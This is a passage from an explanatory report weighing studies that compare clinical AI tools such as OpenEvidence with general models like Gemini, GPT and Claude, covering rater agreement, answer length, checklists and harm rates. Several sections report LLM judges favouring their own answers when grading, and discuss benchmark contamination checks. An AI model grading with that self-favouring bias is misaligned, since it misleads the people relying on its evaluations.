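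Both results can be true because averages vary less than single scores. Suppose that system A's true average is 0.4 points higher than system B's, and that a single score typically differs from its system's true average by 0.7 points, because questions and doctors' judgments vary. A doctor who sees one answer from each system will then score A higher only about 66% of the time. But each doctor in the NYU study rated about 25 answers from each system. An average of 25 scores is typically off by only a fifth as much, so the doctor will put A ahead about 98% of the time. Twelve such doctors could therefore disagree about almost every answer and still rank the two systems the same way.

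The researchers gave the reviewers other figures to defend the ratings. Two doctors' scores for the same answer were within one point of each other 89% to 95% of the time. This is weak evidence of reliability, because two doctors who chose between 3 and 4 by tossing a coin would always be within one point. When the researchers reduced the scale to acceptable (3 or 4) and unacceptable (1 or 2), pairs of raters agreed in roughly 78% to 92% of cases. That is better evidence, although high agreement is also easy to reach when most answers are acceptable.

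The low alpha is therefore a reason to distrust claims about a particular answer, or about a small group of questions such as those on one disease, but not a reason to dismiss the ranking. We also can't tell from the twelve doctors' agreement why they preferred some answers to others. If they all liked the same style of writing, they would produce the same ranking even if the medicine in the answers were equally good.

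### Why the test cannot show that the systems are equally safe

Doctors flagged harmful content and hallucinations at rates that did not differ significantly between the systems, according to Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two systems. If the underlying rates were the same, differences at least this large would occur by chance 55% of the time for harmful content and 42% of the time for hallucinations.

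The results don't show that the six systems are equally safe. Harmful answers were rare, and with about 100 answers from each system, even a large difference in how often they occurred can fail to reach statistical significance. Suppose one system gives harmful advice on five of 100 questions and another on none. McNemar's test treats each of those five questions as a coin toss, so the chance of a split this uneven between equally safe systems is 2 × (½)⁵, or about 6%. This is just above the usual 5% threshold, so a researcher would report no significant difference.

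A system that gives no harmful answers in 100 could still have a true harm rate as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a doctor who asked it 20 questions a day would receive about three harmful answers in a five-day week. Researchers would need about 770 answers from each system to have an 80% chance of telling a harm rate of 3% from one of 1%.

The flags were also somewhat unreliable. The study reported high agreement on them, but when nearly every answer gets a "no", raters agree most of the time even if they disagree on the few doubtful cases. The agreement figure for harm implies that in about 7% of paired ratings, one doctor saw harmful content and the other did not, which is a lot of disagreement for something this rare.

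RCQ can rule out the idea that any of the six systems gave harmful answers all the time. It can't rank them on safety.

### What the raters complained about

The critical reviewer was not satisfied with these flags and asked again for an analysis of how the systems fail. The researchers went back to the comments that raters had written next to scores of 1 or 2. Leaving out refusals, they found 101 comments and sorted them into seven types of error. A comment could count under several types, so the table contains 153 entries.

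| System | Incomplete content | Safety-critical omission | Disorganised | Factual error | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| OpenEvidence | 15 | 12 | 13 | 4 | 8 | 52 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Google AI Overview | 15 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 33 |

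"Other" combines three of the original types: answers that were too wordy or written for the wrong audience, hallucinations or unsupported claims, and answers to a different question from the one asked.

OpenEvidence drew 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers, which fits its low clarity score. But 27 of the 52 complaints about OpenEvidence were about missing content or missing safety information, which is another reason to doubt that its problem was only communication. Only four were about factual errors.

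The table is a poor guide to how often each system fails. Comments were optional, so the table misses low scores that raters didn't explain. For example, UpToDate Expert AI had the lowest average score but drew about as many complaints as GPT-5.2, which had the second-highest average score. Leaving out UpToDate's 19 refusals explains only part of this mismatch. The researchers also created the categories after reading the comments, and they classified the comments without reviewing the full answers. They told the peer reviewers that it would be wrong to present the table as a formal result, and put it in the supplementary material. A proper study of errors would set the categories in advance and have several people classify every answer.

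### Questions typed into a chatbot

The most serious objection to RCQ is that all its questions came from people at one hospital who had chosen to ask a GPT product. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the Real-POCQi study that found OpenEvidence ahead, suggests that clinicians may use general chatbots and specialised tools for different purposes. A doctor might look up a drug dose in OpenEvidence and ask GPT to draft a letter. A test made of GPT queries would then contain more of the work that general models do well.

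The paper's example query supports this worry. It asks for a patient-friendly list of the warning signs that should bring someone with back pain back to the doctor. Sparse Thoughts objects that doctors don't use OpenEvidence or UpToDate to write patient handouts, and that a reference tool's real purpose is to find the relevant guideline and show where it applies. One example can't show how many of the 100 queries were of this kind, but if a large share were, RCQ is partly a test of writing.

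One reply is that clinicians typed the queries during routine care, and a hospital choosing one assistant for its staff will want to know how it handles whatever they ask. Another is that the source of the queries doesn't seem to have favoured GPT in particular, because Gemini scored at least as well. But neither reply helps a hospital that already has a general chatbot and wants to know which product is best for looking things up. That hospital would need the scores for reference questions alone.

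The queries also lacked some of their original context. The researchers had to remove identifying details, and the raters knew neither the doctor who asked each question nor the patient it concerned. This made the answers from all six systems harder to judge, so it probably obscured differences between the systems more than it created them.

### Raters without an answer key

RCQ has no reference answers, so the doctors judged correctness from their own knowledge, with help from the written guide. In a statement that Spichak quotes, UpToDate said that the small sample, which others could not reproduce, and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard made it hard to draw "meaningful conclusions about real-world care".

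The objection would be weaker if each doctor had rated answers in their own field, but Feng and colleagues note that there was "no known matching" of specialists to questions, and that all twelve raters came from a single institution. A neurosurgeon can easily tell whether an answer about a skin disease is well organised, but may not notice that it recommends an outdated treatment.

This could explain why the scores differed most for clarity and least for correctness. Raters outside their field would notice differences in clarity more easily than differences in correctness, even if the systems differed equally in both. So the small gap in correctness is not good evidence either way about whether the clinical tools know as much as the general models. If mistakes in judging correctness were random, they would shrink a real gap, and the general models' true lead could be larger than the doctors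 recorded. If raters assumed fluent answers were correct when unsure, the true lead could be smaller.

An answer key would have been an imperfect solution, because many clinical questions have several defensible answers. The key would also reflect the judgment of the few doctors who wrote it, which is one of the complaints about HealthBench. A better design would have specialists in the subject check each answer's claims against current guidelines, though this would take much longer than rating each answer from 1 to 4.

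### Did the presentation decide it?

The blinding may have been imperfect, because the NYU team left each system's formatting and length unchanged. A rater who used OpenEvidence every day might have recognised its layout or references. The study cannot show how often this happened. Recognition could have raised or lowered OpenEvidence's ratings, since a regular user may like the familiar style or be tired of it.

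Style can also sway raters who don't recognise which tool wrote an answer. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who took no part in the study, told Spichak that such overall judgments favour general models because they are more fluent and conversational. She was not surprised that clinicians had a better experience with them. Sparse Thoughts argues that doctors simply found the chattier model easier to read, and that OpenEvidence's terse answers, built around citations, are closer to a feature than a fault. This argument doesn't quite fit the comments from raters, who complained of disorganisation rather than terseness.

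Answer length may also have influenced the ratings, and its effect is easier to measure. In the Real-POCQi study, Feng and colleagues found that every system won more comparisons than it lost on accuracy and completeness when its answer was the longer of the two. Longer answers may be better, though. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, came closer to isolating the effect of length by asking the same two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by about 0.058 for every additional 1,000 characters. An LLM graded those answers using checklists, so the figure doesn't carry over to doctors using a four-point scale. But both results suggest that when answers differ in length, the difference in their ratings is partly due to length.

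This is why a reviewer proposed matching length or format across the systems. The authors declined, saying that presentation is part of the product. That is a good reason when comparing which product serves a doctor better today, but not when testing whether medical specialisation makes an AI system more knowledgeable, because a company can fix a confusing layout without changing the model's knowledge.

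The problem was made worse because the study used APIs to reach the general models but web pages to reach the clinical tools. Monnerat raises the same caveat in *Frontier AI Takes the Lead in Clinical Benchmarking, but Real-World Questions Persist*. The authors replied that using web pages for the general models too would have added more hidden settings without making the clinical tools any more transparent. They added that hospitals can and often do use the general models through an API, which the clinical tools don't offer.

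The reply is fair, but it doesn't address the risk that copying answers from the web page can damage their formatting or cut them short. Feng and colleagues had access to an OpenEvidence API and used it to avoid this. There is no evidence that the NYU team's copies were damaged, but if some were, the doctors may have marked OpenEvidence down for disorganised answers that looked tidy on its own page. The researchers could check by comparing the copies the doctors saw with the original pages, at least for the 13 complaints about disorganisation.

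### Questions that nobody outside can read

The NYU team published the rating guide and a sample of the material, but not the full set of queries. Withholding the full set protects RCQ from contamination, and this protection is its main advantage over MedQA.

Without access to the queries and answers, other researchers can't check the result. They can't count the patient handouts, look up the 19 questions that UpToDate Expert AI refused, or judge whether a low-scoring answer deserved its score. Sparse Thoughts complains that the paper doesn't print any of the answers that the doctors marked as poor. As a compromise, the study team could let an independent group inspect the material under a confidentiality agreement, or publish the current queries after replacing them with new ones.

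According to Spichak, both Ghassemi and Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, found the RCQ comparisons the most compelling part of the study. Neither was involved in the study, and both said it had limitations. Rodman described it as in line with much of the literature on evaluating AI. The standard in that literature is not high. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, a report for STAT News, notes that few studies have compared these products directly.

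### Citations, speed and cost

The doctors did not rate the quality of the sources behind the answers, so RCQ can't show whether one tool's references are better than another's. This is a large omission in a test of reference tools. A doctor who doubts an answer from OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI is supposed to check the source, and both companies sell their products partly on the ability to do so. A tool with better references could score lower than Gemini on all four qualities the doctors rated and still be the safer choice for a doctor who always checks.

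After the critical reviewer raised citations, speed and cost, the researchers acknowledged in the paper that they had not assessed citations or speed, and left both to future work. They added a list of prices from February 2026. OpenEvidence was free, while an individual subscription that included UpToDate Expert AI cost about $699 a year. GPT-5.2 cost $14 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore cost about 1.4 cents, and $699 would have bought roughly 50,000 of them, not counting charges for the question, web search and the model's reasoning before it answers.

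## Why did a second study find OpenEvidence ahead?

Nobody can yet say for certain, because the second study differed from the NYU study in its questions, doctors, judging method, display of answers and most of its model versions. In June 2026 Feng and colleagues had 149 US doctors compare answers from OpenEvidence with those from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The doctors preferred OpenEvidence on every quality they judged. The study did not test UpToDate Expert AI, so it contradicts the NYU result for only one of the two clinical tools.

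### How the test worked

Real-POCQi stands for Real-world Point-Of-Care Queries, the questions doctors ask while caring for patients. OpenEvidence's own users entered these questions between 7 and 14 June 2026. OpenEvidence ran and paid for the survey. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*, the company approached a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, days after the NYU paper appeared.

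The sample left out follow-up questions, queries in other languages, and requests to translate, summarise or write documents. It contained 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, half of them with details about a patient. Claude Opus 4.6 lightly rewrote each question to remove identifying details. The published set contains the 620 questions that at least one doctor rated. Most of the examples in the paper are short requests for facts, such as the size at which a lung nodule counts as a mass, or how soon after a birth to repeat a blood sugar test in a woman with prediabetes. The researchers added 187 questions from HealthBench to check whether the result held on questions from another source.

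Each doctor received up to 18 questions from their own specialty. For each question, they saw two answers side by side, from two systems drawn at random. They compared the answers on accuracy, usefulness for care, authority of sources, ease of verification and completeness, choosing each time from five options that ranged from "A is much better" through "about equal" to "B is much better".

The survey software gave both answers the same formatting. Two-thirds of the doctors saw only the text, and the rest also saw the citations. The main analysis used the text-only group, because a system's citations can reveal which system it is. Feng planned the analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which.

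Half the ratings took 127 seconds or less. That is enough time to read two answers and form five opinions, but not to look much up, so the results reflect specialists' impressions rather than fact-checking.

### The win difference

The study's main measure is the win difference: the share of comparisons a system wins minus the share it loses. Ties count for neither side. On accuracy, OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons and lost 14.7%, so its win difference was:

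45.0 − 14.7 = 30.3 percentage points

The remaining 40.3% were ties, and the result can look weak or strong depending on whether they are counted. OpenEvidence won fewer than half of all the comparisons, but three-quarters of those in which the doctor had a preference.

It also beat the other two models on accuracy, winning 40.6% of its comparisons with Gemini and 38.1% of those with Claude. Gemini and Claude were almost level. These figures combine results from doctors who saw citations and doctors who did not.

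For the main results, Feng and colleagues averaged each system's win difference against its three rivals. Every win for one system is a loss for another, so the four averages add up to zero, apart from rounding. A negative average therefore means that doctors more often preferred the rivals' answers, not that the system's own answers were bad.

| Win difference, text only (percentage points) | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
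|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

OpenEvidence's leads are far too large to be luck, with a probability below 0.1% on each quality. GPT-5.5 came last on all five.

The highest figure, +38.8, was for source quality, but the doctors judging it could not see the citations. They could judge the sources only from the text, for instance from whether an answer mentioned a specialist society's guideline. The figure is therefore little evidence of whether OpenEvidence's references were sound.

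### Did the lead survive the checks?

Feng and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways. OpenEvidence stayed ahead in all of them, though by very different amounts.

| OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | +24.7 | 18.4 to 30.8 |
| Its answer was the longer of the two | +35.9 | 29.5 to 42.1 |
| Its answer was the shorter of the two | +17.2 | 9.3 to 25.0 |
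| Doctors with an OpenEvidence account | +33.8 | 27.3 to 40.4 |
| Doctors without one | +22.6 | 15.4 to 29.7 |
| Citations shown | +35.7 | 27.8 to 43.5 |
| HealthBench questions | +14.1 | 3.3 to 25.3 |
| Only "much better" counts as a win | +9.6 | 5.4 to 13.9 |

Doctors tended to prefer longer answers from every system, but length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead. Its answers were about as long as Gemini's and Claude's, and doctors still preferred them when they were shorter. Length explains much more of GPT-5.5's last place, because GPT wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. In the few where it wrote the longer one, its win difference on accuracy was +2.1, which is close to even.

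Doctors who used OpenEvidence favoured it by 11 points more than those who didn't. They may have recognised its writing style despite the uniform formatting, or they may use it because they like that kind of answer. But habit isn't the main cause, since doctors without an account also preferred it on all five qualities.

OpenEvidence scored higher on every measure when doctors could see the citations. Good references would explain a higher score for source quality. But its win difference on completeness also rose, from 30.9 to 51.6, although a list of references adds little to what an answer covers. Perhaps the citations let doctors recognise OpenEvidence, or perhaps good references made the whole answer look better. The doctors who saw citations were also a separate group of only 49. The study was right to treat the text-only result as the main one.

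The last row of the table matters most for a doctor choosing a product. When only "much better" counted as a win, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points, against 2.8 for Claude, 0.2 for Gemini and −12.6 for GPT, so most of its accuracy wins were narrow. Its lead on clinical utility was wider by this stricter count, at 19.9 points against 1.8 for Gemini.

### Doctors compared with LLM judges

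The study also tested whether LLMs could have judged the answers in place of the doctors. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each received the pairs of answers that the text-only doctors had seen, without the systems' names, and judged them on the same five qualities.

The LLM judges generally agreed with the doctors that OpenEvidence was best, but ranked the other systems differently. GPT-5.5 was the least reliable judge because it strongly favoured its own answers on accuracy and clinical utility, while the doctors ranked those answers last. All three LLM judges also gave more lopsided verdicts than the doctors did.

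Feng and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Four systems form six pairs, and tau is:

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ 6

The score ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. It is (3 − 3) ÷ 6 = 0 if a judge agrees with the doctors on first place but ranks the other three systems in reverse order.

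Averaged over the five qualities, tau was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. The doctors ranked OpenEvidence first on every quality, and a judge that always ranked it first too could not average below zero, so GPT-5.5 must have put another system first at least once. Combining the three judges into a panel didn't help, as its average was −0.067.

These numbers somewhat understate how well the LLM judges did. The doctors' win differences for Claude and Gemini on accuracy were −1.5 and −2.1, which is practically a tie, yet ranking Gemini ahead of Claude lowered a judge's tau by a third of a point. The judges also ran with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more.

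The experiment is still relevant to the NYU study, which used a panel of judges from the same three model families to grade HealthBench. It supports the suspicion that LLM judges favour their own answers. But if that bias were strong enough to decide a whole comparison, the judges should have ranked general models first here too, and they mostly did not.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) later measured the bias more precisely. Eight models answered all 620 Real-POCQi questions and then ranked the answers, including their own. The study compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. If a model ranked its own answer third and the others ranked it fifth on average, the bias was two places. Because both rankings are of the same answer, its quality cancels out.

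All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.68 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also on the NYU panel. Telling the judges the source of each answer slightly reduced the bias, so they were probably responding to a familiar style rather than a name. Judges favoured answers from their own model family about as strongly, but the experiment could not separate this from the preference for their own answers. Ansari and colleagues did not test OpenEvidence or use the doctors' ratings, so their study can't show which ranking was right.

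### The weak points, and what the authors reply

OpenEvidence had a home advantage, because the test consisted of questions typed by its users, and its engineers have spent years adapting the product to such questions. Feng and colleagues accept that doctors may send certain kinds of question to a specialised tool, and say that a product tuned for its users should be expected to please them. They point out that OpenEvidence also led on all five qualities on HealthBench. This is a good but incomplete reply, because the lead on accuracy there was 14.1 points instead of 24.7. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be chance, but a smaller lead on HealthBench is also what we would expect if OpenEvidence had a home advantage in this test.

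OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, of whom 214 responded and 149 (1.2%) finished the study. The authors acknowledge that these doctors may differ from the rest. Doctors who like OpenEvidence may well be the most likely to answer its email, even among those without an account. Blinding limits this bias, since goodwill can help OpenEvidence only if a doctor can tell which answer it wrote. But blinding does not help if the volunteers share a preference for dense, guideline-heavy answers.

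The doctors often disagreed with one another, as they had in the NYU study. Cohen's kappa, which is read in the same way as Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and 0.09 for verifiability. The paper describes most of these values as "moderate to high", which overstates the agreement. Two doctors who saw the same pair chose options within one step of each other 74% to 77% of the time, but two people choosing among the five options at random would do so 52% of the time. As with the NYU ratings, this is a reason to distrust any single verdict, but not an average over hundreds of comparisons. Recalculating the uncertainty to allow for the habits of individual doctors hardly changed the result for OpenEvidence.

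The general models also received each question directly, with little instruction about clinical use, whereas OpenEvidence's product is designed for readers who are clinicians. In the paper's sample screen, one of the two answers about blood tests after weight-loss surgery ends with advice for patients to follow the schedule set by their surgical team. A doctor doesn't need that advice, and one line of instructions would probably have removed it.

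The researchers concede that better prompts might improve the general models. They say the results should be read as comparing the systems as a clinician would use them through an ordinary interface, not at their best. But they used APIs, which leave out any instructions the makers build into their chat apps. We don't know how much a good prompt would have narrowed the gap, though it would be easy to test.

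### The two studies side by side

| | NYU study (RCQ test) | Real-POCQi study |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 queries to NYU Langone's internal GPT system | 620 rewritten queries to OpenEvidence, plus 187 from HealthBench |
| Raters | 12 doctors at one institution, no known matching to topics | 149 doctors in 36 states, matched by specialty |
| Judgment | Each answer alone, from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side, five options |
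| Qualities in both | Correctness, completeness | Accuracy, completeness |
| Other qualities | Safety, clarity | Clinical utility, source quality, verifiability |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Web page, by hand | API |
| Formatting | Each system's own | The same for all |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Date of OpenEvidence's answers | February 2026 | June 2026 |
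| Public data | Rating guide and a sample | All questions, answers and ratings, with the analysis code |

The difference in questions could reverse the result. Each team took its questions from users of one product and found that kind of product ahead. Doctors seem to divide their questions between tools. Adam Rodman, who took part in neither study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. The Real-POCQi sample excluded writing tasks, while the one example query in the NYU paper is a writing task. But the source of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also led on HealthBench, which came from neither product.

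Having doctors rate answers in their own specialty could reverse the result on accuracy, because specialists are less likely to miss a mistake in a fluent answer. This explanation is a guess, since neither team had specialists and non-specialists rate the same answers.

The difference between paired choices and separate scores probably didn't reverse the result on its own. Feng and colleagues cite research in which direct comparisons were more accurate than scoring against set criteria, particularly in fields that need expertise. But *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two methods sometimes disagreed in an analysis of 26,804 blinded choices by clinicians who had also scored the answers separately. The model that clinicians preferred most often, GPT-OSS 120B, received a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 5.0% for DeepSeek-Chat,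 which came third. Features such as length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than their own scores for accuracy and harmlessness did.

The models in that study were not all tested on the same cases, so the comparison is rough. It still shows that a preferred answer is not necessarily safer, and Feng and colleagues did not ask about safety. But a bias toward polished answers would also affect the NYU team's separate scores, so it gives no particular reason to expect OpenEvidence to do better when answers are compared in pairs.

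The two studies rated some different qualities, which affected the size of their results more than the direction. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, which Feng and colleagues did not ask about. In the Real-POCQi study, it did best on source quality, which the NYU team did not rate. But the studies also disagree on accuracy and completeness, which both covered.

Differences in access and formatting could account for a good part of the reversal. The NYU raters complained that OpenEvidence's answers were disorganised. Feng and colleagues took the text from an API and laid out every answer in the same way, which would have removed any such fault. A tidy answer may also seem more accurate and complete than a messy one with the same content. But doctors who use OpenEvidence don't see this uniform layout. The paediatrician Joel Selanikio told Spichak that he gets better answers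 from OpenEvidence partly because its layout suits clinicians. If many doctors agree, the Real-POCQi design took away one of the product's strengths.

The second study tested newer general models, which should have made it harder for OpenEvidence to come out ahead, so the change in versions probably doesn't explain the result. GPT may be an exception, since it fell from second place in the NYU study to last in this one. Much of its low score came from the brevity of GPT-5.5's answers.

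Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most useful comparison because both studies tested it, each time with web search on and the randomness of its answers set to a minimum. In February it scored 3.62 to OpenEvidence's 3.24, the widest lead of any general model, but in June doctors preferred OpenEvidence. Because the rival was the same, either OpenEvidence improved in the four months between, or the change of questions, doctors and display made the difference.

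OpenEvidence quite possibly improved between February and June. The company updates its product without version numbers, so the authors could identify the version they tested only by its date, 15 June 2026. But nobody put the same questions to the February and June versions, so the size of any improvement is unknown. The company has since replaced the June version. TechTarget reported in September that the company now cites the study as the standard by which clinical tools should be judged.

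### One benchmark, two winners

Both studies also used HealthBench, and this is where their results conflict most. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored 62.6 while the general models scored between 77.0 and 88.0. In the Real-POCQi study, doctors who compared answers to HealthBench questions preferred OpenEvidence on all five qualities.

The second study used doctors instead of LLMs as judges, and had them choose between two answers instead of scoring against a checklist. It also tested OpenEvidence nine months later, since the tool's HealthBench answers in the NYU study dated from September 2025. The samples differed too, with 500 prompts in one study and 187 in the other. Given these differences, the two results don't show that LLM judges got HealthBench wrong and doctors got it right.

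The switch from LLM judges to doctors is the least convincing of the three explanations. When Feng and colleagues had LLMs choose between pairs of answers, the LLMs mostly agreed that OpenEvidence was best, so an LLM judge doesn't automatically prefer a general model.

The checklist is a more likely explanation. As the haemophilia case showed, a reply can lose many points for leaving out advice that a doctor doesn't need. The Real-POCQi doctors had no checklist and judged which answer would be more useful for providing good care, and a physician may hardly notice that such advice is missing. If so, both results can be correct, because the general models met more of the checklist criteria and OpenEvidence wrote answers that doctors found more useful to themselves.

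Ansari and colleagues found that removing the judging criteria hardly changed their LLM judges' rankings. The judges agreed on the better of two answers 91.5% of the time with and without them. But those criteria were five broad qualities, the same for every question. A HealthBench checklist contains specific demands written for a single conversation and leaves much less to the judge's taste, so removing it could change the rankings more.

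OpenEvidence's nine months of development may have contributed as much to its lead as the checklist did. The two explanations would be easy to separate, because the June answers are public and anyone could grade OpenEvidence's replies to the 187 HealthBench questions with the original checklists. If OpenEvidence still scored far below the general models, the checklist would explain why the studies disagree, whereas a score level with theirs would show that the product had improved.

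### What the public data could settle

Feng and colleagues released the questions, the answers, every rating and their code. Ansari and colleagues have reused the questions, but no independent reanalysis of the doctors' ratings seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

Such a reanalysis could test the idea that doctors need different tools for different questions. Half of the sampled questions included details about a patient. If OpenEvidence is strongest at looking things up, its lead should be smaller on those questions, for which Rodman would use a general model.

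A new round of ratings could narrow down the cause, since the NYU team's rating guide and the Real-POCQi answers are both public. Doctors from various specialties could score those answers one at a time from 1 to 4, as the NYU raters did. If they rated Gemini higher, even though matched specialists preferred OpenEvidence on the same answers, the raters and the scale would explain the reversal. If they also preferred OpenEvidence, the cause would have to be the questions, the formatting or the new version. Matched specialists could also compare answers to the NYU questions, but only once the NYU team shares them. Feng and colleagues say they did not trace the disagreement further because they didn't have the questions.

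## What have other tests of these systems found?

The largest independent test, called NOHARM, found that OpenEvidence and three other clinical tools gave dangerously flawed advice less often than any of the general models. Smaller studies found that OpenEvidence cites real papers and errs on the side of caution in emergencies, but they did not compare it with the leading general models. None of these tests included UpToDate Expert AI.

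### How NOHARM measures harm

NOHARM stands for Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine. ARISE, a research network of clinicians and data scientists based at Stanford and Harvard, built it from real written consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient. The researchers chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. They also made ten variants of each case that should not affect the advice, which brought the total to 1,100 tasks.

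Each system writes an assessment and a plan. To grade the plans, the researchers had eight LLMs propose good and bad actions for every case, such as ordering a test, prescribing a drug or making a referral. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 actions, about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action from 1 to 9.

| Rating | What counts as an error | Possible harm | Weight in the score |
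|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving the action out | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Leaving it out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Leaving it out | Mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Neither | None assigned | One-third |
| 3 | Recommending the action | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Recommending it | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Recommending it | Severe | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

The main score, F1, combines two fractions. Recall is the share of the appropriate actions, by weight, that the plan includes. Precision is the share of the plan's listed actions, again by weight, that are appropriate. Then:

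F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For a patient with a simple bladder infection, the physicians might rate an antibiotic 9, a urine test 8 and advice on when to come back 7. Those ratings carry weights of 24, 8 and 1, which total 33. A plan with only the urine test and the advice contains nothing wrong, so its precision is 100%, but its recall is only (8 + 1) ÷ 33, or 27%, and its F1 is 43%. A plan with only the antibiotic has a recall of 73% and an F1 of 84%.

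Two Gemini models grade the plans. One matches each plan to the list of actions, and the other checks the result. They agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. The grading is less subjective than on HealthBench, because the models mainly decide whether a plan includes a particular action, not whether it explains the action well.

### Who came first, and by how much

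In the first version, from December 2025, a clinical tool narrowly came first. ICT&Health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* gives LiSA, a tool from the medical publisher AMBOSS, an overall score of 62.3%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.9%. Glass Health, another clinical tool, scored 59.0%, and GPT-5 scored 58.3%.

OpenEvidence was missing because ARISE had no API access to it. The researchers typed 100 cases into the major clinical tools by hand and showed each company its own results. Palmer reports that they then published a sample of the cases with their grading code, partly to persuade the companies that the test was fair. Four companies opened their APIs: OpenEvidence, AMBOSS, Glass Health and Doximity, which runs a professional network for US doctors. Wolters Kluwer did not take part. Peter Bonis told Palmer there was reason to be "a little bit cautious", and a spokesperson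 said the company evaluates research requests carefully.

The updated results of 13 July 2026 favoured the clinical tools much more clearly.

| Advice followed | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| LiSA, the best clinical tool | 2.9% |
| The worst of the four clinical tools | 5.4% |
| The best general model | 8.9% |
| The worst general model | 24.6% |
| None: the doctor does nothing | 37% |

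The general models in this comparison were 20 well-known LLMs. OpenEvidence and others give a total of 45 models, which probably includes older ones that ARISE ran for historical comparison. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

LiSA also had the highest F1, at 86.15%, according to AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026). ARISE had thoroughly revised the test in the seven months between the two scores, so the 24-point rise doesn't show that LiSA improved by that much. None of the differences among the four were statistically significant, so LiSA can't be called the best clinical tool on this result.

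AMBOSS nevertheless advertised first place in the API test, and Doximity advertised first place in what it called the "real-world clinical sample", apparently the 100 cases that the researchers had typed in by hand. In July, Mullie (2026) wrote on Doximity's blog that the company's tool had outperformed OpenEvidence, in a post titled *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI*. In October, the blog carried nearly the same text under the name of another executive, Phull (2026), as *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*. This version did not mention OpenEvidence.

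### How far to trust the clinical tools' lead

Judge bias probably doesn't explain the lead. The grading models were general models from Google, so a preference for their own style should have hurt the clinical tools. Answer length probably doesn't explain it either, since penalising long answers hardly changed the ranking.

The companies could have tuned their products to the test, because 30% of the cases had been public since 16 June. ARISE checked for this by building two systems that had the public answers, one in its instructions and the other in its training data. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the tested systems showed this pattern, which is good evidence that they had not memorised the answers.

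The check would miss more general tuning. A company that had seen its results and the grading code would know that omissions lowered scores the most. It could instruct its product to list every test, warning and follow-up step, which would raise its scores equally on public and private cases. This might also help patients, but the higher scores would not be evidence that medical specialisation had made the underlying model more knowledgeable.

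ARISE also tested the systems with the question alone and with a prompt that asked for a complete plan in about 200 or 500 words. The general models needed the prompt to do their best, while several clinical tools did better without it, probably because their makers had already built in similar instructions. When one leading general model reviewed another's plan, the result scored 2.6 points higher on average than when a model reviewed its own. Part of the gap between general models and clinical tools may therefore come from how people use them.

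Web search may explain another part of the difference. The NYU and Real-POCQi teams both turned it on for the general models, but ARISE's description of its methods doesn't mention it. If the general models in ARISE's test ran without search, the clinical tools had an advantage that users of general chatbots can remove by turning search on.

The harm rates also assume that a doctor follows the plan exactly and adds nothing, so they don't predict how many patients would be hurt. The grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Many of the omissions were about counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. But this strictness applied to every system, so it casts more doubt on the size of the rates than on the systems' ranking.

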